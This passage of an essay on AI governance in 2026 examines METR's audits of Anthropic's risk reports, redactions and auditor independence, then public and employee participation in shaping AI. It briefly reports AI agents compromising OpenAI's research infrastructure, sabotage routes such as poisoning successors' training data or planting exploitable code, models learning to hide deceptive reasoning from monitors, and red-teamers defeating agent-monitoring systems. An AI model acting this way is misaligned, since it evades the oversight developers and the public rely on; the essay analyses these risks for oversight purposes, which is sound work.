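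There is much less evidence that a report has changed how anyone develops AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI mostly made decisions in response to events and reported on them afterwards. On July 20, it shut down the service that ran its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but OpenAI links much of that growth to its response to the Hugging Face incident.

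According to the September report, the chips allocated to OpenAI's Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week after the company restricted those models in August. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the loss. These changes would have been hard to learn about without the report. Help Net Security concludes that restricting one model may shift computing to other research instead of slowing AI development overall. A pause that applies to a single model could therefore leave the company's total research effort almost unchanged.

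A report can also affect decisions before it is written, if managers avoid doing things they would be embarrassed to disclose. Outsiders would rarely see this. California's regulator is better placed to, since it receives confidential summaries every quarter and could ask each developer what it changed after the previous summary.

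## Outside checks on developers' reports

When a regulator asks a company what it changed, somebody outside the company has to see the underlying evidence to check whether the answer is right. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, has reviewed such evidence at Anthropic repeatedly since 2025, each time with Anthropic's permission.

### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a practice report on "sabotage risk", the danger that a model pursuing its own aims would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, several of which involved self-developing AI. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors or leave weaknesses in code for them to exploit. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, arguing that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not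 dependably hide their reasoning, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a ten-week exchange. Anthropic gave a small METR team both the full draft of the report and the version it planned to publish, along with an internal team's criticism of the draft. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions on which its judgement would depend. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave those thoughts out, which would falsely reassure anyone checking its reasoning for signs of trouble.

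Anthropic first answered that the amount of this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An early draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

The review was weaker at catching a company that meant to mislead, and METR did not think its methods would stand up to a developer that tried to game them. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer models.

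Anthropic could read METR's text before publication to check that it revealed no secrets, but made no changes. Anthropic had also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable.

### A survey of 16 people

METR (2026) next reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and then the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative.

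The most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and another who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so sixteen such answers can't establish that the risk is very low.

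Five employees gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the model's abilities, since nobody questioned the employees who had given reassuring answers. One of the five also never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below half and one gave no clear answer.

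The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Employees were told that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

Anthropic had set out to show that AI could not fully automate its research. METR's most far-reaching objection was that research could speed up dramatically long before full automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, people might still choose the overall direction while progress went much faster than they could manage.

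METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a whole field. Those months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but such evidence is not available before a model is released, when a decision about the risk is most useful.

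The review took nine weeks and came out on May 8. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of the whole review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR said it wanted to move towards agreements without a general veto.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic published its next risk report, 186 pages long, on August 14. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best tests were no longer informative, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed.

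METR had started a much deeper investigation two days earlier. The investigation ended on October 29, and on November 5 METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR used both a private version of the August report and the public one for the review, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

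Rodriguez gives an example in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic had told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was true, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.1, so readers couldn't tell from it how close Anthropic was to the doubling that its policy set as a threshold.

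#### What METR saw and measured

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how training methods had improved, figures on computing and staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research AI had done by itself. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with the two employees it thought knew most about the question. Anthropic declined a few requests as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

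The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each Claude model's score against time and found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument became hard to defend once the internal models were included.

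METR combined the scores with the other evidence it had seen and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for the chance that the index, or METR's reading of it, is misleading. Across this range, Anthropic would make between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

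Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits the estimate. But METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025, and the public version omits most of its reasoning for the 80% figure.

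METR did not find any shortage of computing power, data or ideas that seemed likely to stop progress within 12 months. Its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it did not have much confidence in its latest view.

#### Grounds for doubt

The philosopher Toby Ord offered the best-known objection, which is that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and this usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose the index used to rise by ten points a year and then rose by 19, or 1.9 times the old pace. If five of the 19 points came from a jump that will not recur every year, only 14 reflect a faster trend, and the figure falls to 1.4. Ord's own estimate was about 1.4, which is within the range that METR said would not surprise it but just outside the confidence interval for the index.

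METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version gave a figure close to two, so it is less likely that one odd test produced the result. The checks do less to answer Ord's objection, which is about what the steeper line means.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, so the company may partly have been catching up. METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes the possibility that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR also warns that it could have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects. METR's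 team disagreed about how to weigh these considerations.

The staff surveys leave the effect on the pace of research uncertain because estimates of how productivity converts into progress differ. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold gain would raise the pace of research by about 60% under the conversion implied by Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview. It would nearly triple the pace under the conversion that Redwood Research's author guessed.

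I would not put much weight on the difference between 1.9 and 2, but the direction is fairly secure.

 Even Ord's figure implies that research is going considerably faster than before, which Anthropic's public report had acknowledged in much vaguer terms.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose what access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

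Readers therefore know what METR believes but often not why. Rodriguez reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. This reliance matters more because, according to uncutnews.ch, METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

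Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the decision on the day of publication. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. Publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and McCandlish argued that this would increase the risks METR was worried about.

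The second reason is much better than the first. Every company would like to keep its methods from competitors, but a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous if many people had it. The two reasons cover much the same material, so outsiders can't tell which one explains a particular gap. In the 2025 pilot, METR publicly judged whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's. A similar verdict on the November redactions would have given readers a good deal of information without revealing any secrets.

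Thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the assessment at all. In the same post, Thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full version. This would avoid the roadmap problem if Congress kept the document confidential, though members would need expert help to understand it.

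The redactions also distorted the debate about METR's findings. Critics such as Ord concentrated on the benchmark scores because those were what they could see. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but critics cannot examine the main reason. A second independent group could read the redacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, so that outsiders would not have to rely on one organisation's judgement.

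Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its securities filing that it had met its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that the company seemed to have crossed it. McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood, so METR may have hastened the announcement, or the company may have been about to make it anyway. METR certainly corrected the public record, but the correction came 12 weeks after the August report was published. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that previously took almost six months.

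### Access to people as well as models

An outsider who tests only a finished model would miss most of the evidence of how fast research is moving. That evidence is in spending, experiments, unreleased models and the accounts of the people doing the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from 2025, does not require that kind of access. Evaluators can use it to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. Staff from METR (2025) helped to write it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without learning that a company's research had doubled in speed.

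Brundage and colleagues (2026) go further with four "AI assurance levels", summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, which range from limited assurance (AAL-1) to very high assurance (AAL-4). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors have deep access for months. They examine how the company governs itself, manages risk and protects its systems, and can interview staff to learn whether they follow the written procedures. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this in length and depth, but METR was investigating the pace of research, not auditing the company's safety.

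An embedded auditor would stay at the company. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable candidate. KSL reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this plan but was a good example of why the plan makes sense.

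The main advantage of an embedded auditor is that they can raise problems sooner. They could have seen the benchmark trend steepen during the year and questioned the August wording before it went out. They could also notice things that no one would think to ask about in a formal request, such as a team that has quietly stopped reading its agents' code. Comprehension audits more or less require an embedded auditor.

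Continuing access also makes an auditor a target for thieves. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A group holding several companies' research secrets would be worth a far more determined attack, so a company has a legitimate reason to insist that its most sensitive files stay on its own computers.

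### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. This is much better than having an auditor who is paid by the company it examines. But Anthropic still decided whether METR could have access, what it could see and what it could publish, and METR needs companies to invite it back.

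Capture occurs when an examiner starts to serve the interests of the organisation it examines, usually without being bribed. An auditor may soften a criticism to keep a good working relationship, or adopt the staff's view of what is normal. There is no sign of capture in METR's reviews of Anthropic, two of which publicly contradicted the company. The temptation would be greater for a smaller group with one important client.

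The best evidence on how auditors' reports depend on who appoints them comes from a different industry. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other people repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

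The experiment changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than one of the pace of AI research. Still, paying auditors from a shared fund and having an outside body assign them would remove their most obvious reasons to please a company, and neither would require anyone to reveal technical secrets.

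Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so by August, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A review commissioned by the trustees would be somewhat more independent than one commissioned by managers. Hadfield and Clark have proposed that governments license private auditors. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, but companies might still choose the most lenient of those licensed.

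Embedding auditors in a company makes capture more likely, because they get to know the people whose work they check. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to station examiners inside large banks, and in 2009 an internal report led by the finance professor David Beim criticised them for deferring too much to the banks. Rotating auditors between companies would help, though each rotation loses some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile. Having a second team re-examine a few of their findings would probably have a smaller drawback.

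Donors can also be biased. People who fund research on AI risk tend to be worried about it, and a company might fairly ask whether METR would be as pleased to find that nothing had changed. However, METR accepted several reassuring conclusions in 2025 and early 2026, which counts against this suspicion.

### Freedom to publish and the duty to act

An auditor's right to publish matters most when the findings are bad, because that is when a company would most want to veto them. METR's terms improved in this respect between May and November, since the later terms let it publish its overall conclusions however much evidence Anthropic removed. The terms were looser in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because any of the four could withdraw partway through. A company that expected a damaging result could have avoided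 it by leaving, although its absence might have attracted attention.

A reasonable rule would let a company remove technical details, but not conclusions, from the auditor's report and require it to give the full version to a government body. The auditor should also be able to report an urgent danger without waiting for the company to finish its edits.

Even a frank report may change nothing if the company can ignore it. No one could have compelled Anthropic to respond to METR's assessment, and New York City's law on hiring audits doesn't require employers to respond to the findings either. Companies working on self-developing AI could at first have a fairly modest duty to answer each serious finding in writing by a set date, and to hold back any expansion of their agents' powers until the auditor accepts the answer.

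Some findings from outside checks are easier to act on than others. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October one person each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Engineers can fix a vulnerability and ask the tester to try again. If a check finds that research is going twice as fast as before, there is no similar fix, and somebody with authority has to decide whether that pace is acceptable.

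Governments have begun to make outside checks mandatory. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This would address the most basic weakness of METR's reviews, which is that a company can decline to have one. But the audits may come too late. In its 12-month outlook, METR found nothing likely to hold progress back, and that period ends before the first Illinois audit is due. Anthropic also finished training three internal models in about four months of 2026, so a developer could finish several models between yearly audits.

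The same practical standard applies to the White House agreement on external evaluators from autumn 2026. Such an agreement does more than a company's invitation if evaluators still get access when the company would prefer to keep them out, and if someone has to respond to their findings.

### Too few auditors

All these proposals need people who understand how companies train frontier models but have no stake in the results. Most people with that knowledge probably work for the companies, which can pay them in shares.

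The same few organisations therefore keep appearing. METR lists eight reviews, evaluations and tests of company systems between March and early November 2026, not counting the eleven-week assessment or the four-company pilot. It also helped write the standard for evaluators and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Its experience is valuable, but hardly anyone else has seen enough to notice if it makes a mistake.

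By a rough calculation, demand for investigations could quickly exceed supply. One team can complete at most four eleven-week investigations a year. Investigating four companies every quarter would mean 16 investigations a year, which would require at least four full teams and leave them no time for follow-up. Smaller developers, and university groups like the one with the self-rewriting agent, would not be investigated at all.

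METR's fundraising suggests that money is not the main constraint on outside audits. Training auditors takes longer than raising money, and an auditor who has never worked on a large model may not know what to ask. Hiring former company researchers would help, provided they gave up their shares and did not audit their old teams. Auditors could also use AI to search records and rerun analyses, but using the audited company's own model would mean relying on the system whose influence they were checking.

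## Consulting the people affected

Outside auditors can establish how fast a company's research is moving, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Stakeholder engagement is meant to give the people who bear that risk a say, though in practice the term can cover anything from sending them a leaflet to giving them a veto.

### Degrees of participation

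Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the best-known way of sorting these arrangements. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in plans for poor neighbourhoods, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they gave people over the result. The last column of the table applies the ranking to the university team whose self-rewriting coding agent would send patches to open-source projects run by volunteers.

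| Rung | What happens | With the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Organisers put people on a committee to win their support | The team lists two volunteers as advisers and never asks their advice |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers treat people's objections as the problem | The team runs a workshop to cure volunteers of their fear of AI |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | The team announces that patches are coming |
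| 4. Consultation | People give opinions, which the organisers may ignore | The team sends out a survey |
| 5. Placation | People advise, perhaps from a few seats on a board, but others decide | Two volunteers join a steering group of nine |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | Neither side can change the agent's limits alone |
| 7. Delegated power | The people affected hold most of the votes | A volunteer-led panel decides where the agent may send patches |
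| 8. Citizen control | The people affected run the programme | The volunteers run the agent |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. Informing and consulting people can be good first steps, but they are tokenism if the organisers offer nothing else.

Even limited participation can improve a decision. In Denver, planners thought that residents whose local shops overcharged them needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up new sources of credit.

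A high rung on Arnstein's ladder does not guarantee a fair decision either. If the volunteers controlled the coding agent, they might accept a risk that fell mainly on the users of their software, who would have no vote. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder treats the powerless as a single bloc, even though they often disagree.

### From the invitation to the reply

Suppose the university team decides to consult people before its next run. It can easily find the volunteers, but it may forget the job applicants whom the agent's software could one day assess. A random sample of the public would avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, but it would include few members of a small group that faced most of the harm. If that group made up 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, so the team would need to invite more separately.

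The participants then need the page or two of information about the agent that the ethics committee never received. They also need to understand it. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where Black residents asked why the white part of their neighbourhood would get four playgrounds and theirs only two. An official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. Most residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. An AI researcher could easily win agreement in the same way without meaning to, so it would help if participants had their own technical adviser.

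The choice of question can determine the result of a consultation. At a tense meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which hardly anyone would oppose. The residents wanted to know why they had had no part in writing the proposal. The university team could similarly ask volunteers how to label the agent's patches when many volunteers would rather not receive any.

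The team must also decide how to combine the answers. If 60 of 100 projects want the patches, a majority vote would let the agent send them to all 100. If each project decided for itself, the agent could send them only to those 60. Individual choice works for patches, but a public release of the agent's code can't be limited to the people who agree to it.

Finally, before participants answer any questions, the team should tell them who will reply, by what date, and what will stay on hold until then. The reply should give reasons for rejecting any proposal. Otherwise, participants cannot tell whether anyone read what they wrote.

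All this takes weeks, so the team would have to consult people about the agent's limits before the run, and consult them again before relaxing any limit.

### Guidance and practice

Official guidance on AI strongly encourages stakeholder participation, but companies seem to practise a much narrower version of it. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the two in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

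Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to shift power towards the people a system affects. The same number thought it would help developers understand where people would use the system, and 22 thought it would help developers anticipate risks.

The practitioners mostly had customers in mind. When asked why they involved stakeholders in a particular system, 58% chose understanding people's needs, 48% chose making the product easier to use, and only 11% chose giving a say to the people affected. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved them.

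Developers also tended to involve people late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, and by that stage the developer has usually decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide a system's purpose. One had warned managers of a serious risk to a vulnerable group and summed up their attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

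These figures come from a small convenience sample. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through an online panel that could not filter for AI workers directly, so they relied partly on people's own accounts of their experience. The survey found that developers were no more likely to involve the public when their system affected it, but four per cent of 130 is only about five people, so the test could have missed a real difference. The survey also covered commercial AI in general. The few companies at the frontier may behave differently, and several have run much more ambitious experiments.

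### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to test having members of the public write the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

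The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant, which left 275 of those statements.

The organisers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

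*score* = *share agreeing in group A* × *share agreeing in group B*

The cut-off was 0.723. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 50% of B support a statement, it has almost 82% support overall, but it scores only 0.475 and fails. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule. The scoring partly addresses that objection, since one large group cannot outvote another, but it protects only the groups the software finds. If 35 members of group A object to a statement that everyone else supports, the score is still 0.95. The score also depends on the number of groups. If the software had found five groups, 90% support in each would have given a score of 0.59, and the same statement would have failed.

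Huang and colleagues reworded the chosen statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI used instructions like these to choose between pairs of answers, and the new model learned from those choices which kind of answer to give. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

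About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessible answers, including for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question does not contain the answer.

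This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked. The researchers compared only one model of each kind, so some of the difference in bias could be due to chance, and they did not measure how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way obey each principle in their constitution.

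#### What became of it

Anthropic used one result of this research when it released Claude 3 in 2024, adding a principle on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its short list of principles with a 79-page constitution. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the new document neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons.

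Anthropic may have absorbed some of the lessons without saying so, which makes it hard to prove that it ignored them. Abiri's distinction between transparency and legitimacy is easier to defend. Anthropic published its reasoning at great length, but publication does not make a company answerable to the people its model affects. Anthropic could have started by briefly explaining which public principles it had kept and why it had dropped the others.

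Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Earlier models thus had an acknowledged part in shaping their successors' values, but Abiri could not find a similar acknowledgement for the 1,002 Americans.

### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), and the winning teams had members from 12 countries.

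One team had encouraging results when it looked for policies that would appeal across party lines. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so consulting people once may not be enough. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach.

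OpenAI then set up its own team to turn public input into changes to its models. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

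The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed concerns that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read the responses of a much larger group.

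The automated method is a small example of self-developing AI, since models draft rules for later models and judge the drafts. OpenAI's staff still reviewed the proposals. The company acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate, because people would find it harder to understand.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also published the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it overlooked. But it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it was least willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. The published agreement figure compares people's views with a document and does not measure changes in a model's behaviour. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, though a careful and unusually open form of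 it.

### What the companies did not ask

All these projects were about how a model should behave. The invitation in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reads "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!". OpenAI also limited its grants to model behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), although it recognised that democratic oversight could benefit other matters, such as AI's economic impact.

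The consultation gave people no way to object to the company building a more powerful chatbot. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not make the AI do this. They would presumably have removed "Do not let this AI design the next one" for the same reason. They acknowledged this limitation and warned that their work might distract people from the need for public input into companies' decisions.

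Starting with behaviour is practical because most people can compare two answers from a chatbot, and a company can change a rule about politeness without spending much. The decision to begin a training run is harder to consult people about because it depends on secret plans, uncertain forecasts and a great deal of money.

A company could ask the public some useful questions about self-development without revealing secrets. It could ask whether a person should have to approve each successor, what evidence people would want before AI agents took over safety monitoring, or how long a delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. The answers would help most before the company wrote its thresholds, when they could still affect what triggers a pause.

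### Token participation and its critics

The most familiar criticism is that participation can be a form of public relations. Arnstein described citizen committees that served mainly as letterheads, which officials used to promote their plans. A company could use a survey of 1,000 people in much the same way. Teams funded by OpenAI grants found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. This confidence would be a real benefit if the public then got to help guide AI, but otherwise it would mostly benefit the company's reputation.

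One way to tell the difference is to look for a decision that went against what the company wanted. None of the published results from these experiments clearly includes one, but these were early research projects, and their organisers described them as such. It would also be unreasonable to expect a company to adopt every popular proposal, since participants may not have seen the evidence against it. OpenAI pointed out that its participants judged individual answers without considering side effects such as large-scale political manipulation.

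Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. A woman whom Arnstein quotes complained that the person asking the questions got $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. The volunteers who maintain open-source software already work for free, and advising the university team takes time away from checking patches. Paying them is the obvious answer. One of OpenAI's grant teams, for example, built a platform that pays African artists and designers who teach AI systems about their work. But payment would not help much if dozens of AI projects wanted to consult the same volunteers, so the projects would need to share what they learned.

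The hardest criticism to answer concerns general-purpose systems. Teachers at one school can say what they need from a tutoring program because they know the pupils and the lessons, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot consult every school, clinic and court that may use it. An average of their wishes might suit none of them. Consulting even some of them is difficult. A grant team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and two other local languages.

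A common proposal is to set only the broad limits centrally and leave the rest to people closer to each use. OpenAI has suggested that it might one day offer several sets of default behaviour for people with different values. This could work well for a chatbot's manners, but it doesn't help with decisions about the pace of research, because a dangerous successor built for one country would put others at risk too.

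### Employees as stakeholders

A company's staff have an advantage over the public because they already know much of what the company is doing and the company needs them. They are also affected in the same ways as everyone else, and they may lose their jobs to automation sooner than most.

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day, when thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and more than 1,300 by August 4.

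As thezvi points out, the letter asked for the means to slow AI down later, though some news reports described it as a call for a slowdown. People who thought a slowdown premature could still support the letter. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also means that the signatures cannot be counted as votes for a slowdown.

According to figures reproduced by thezvi, 546 employees of Anthropic signed the letter, as did 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its AI division, DeepMind. These are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many do not work on research and some may not have seen the letter. The letter shows that concern is common among people who know the work well, but it can't show how common, because the signatories chose themselves.

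The letter had support from management as well as workers. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. Signing is fairly safe for employees whose boss has already signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), so almost a quarter apparently saw some risk in being identified.

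The letter won some political support. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate without waiting for anyone else. By October, President Trump was arguing against slowing down, citing competition with China.

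#### Bargaining power

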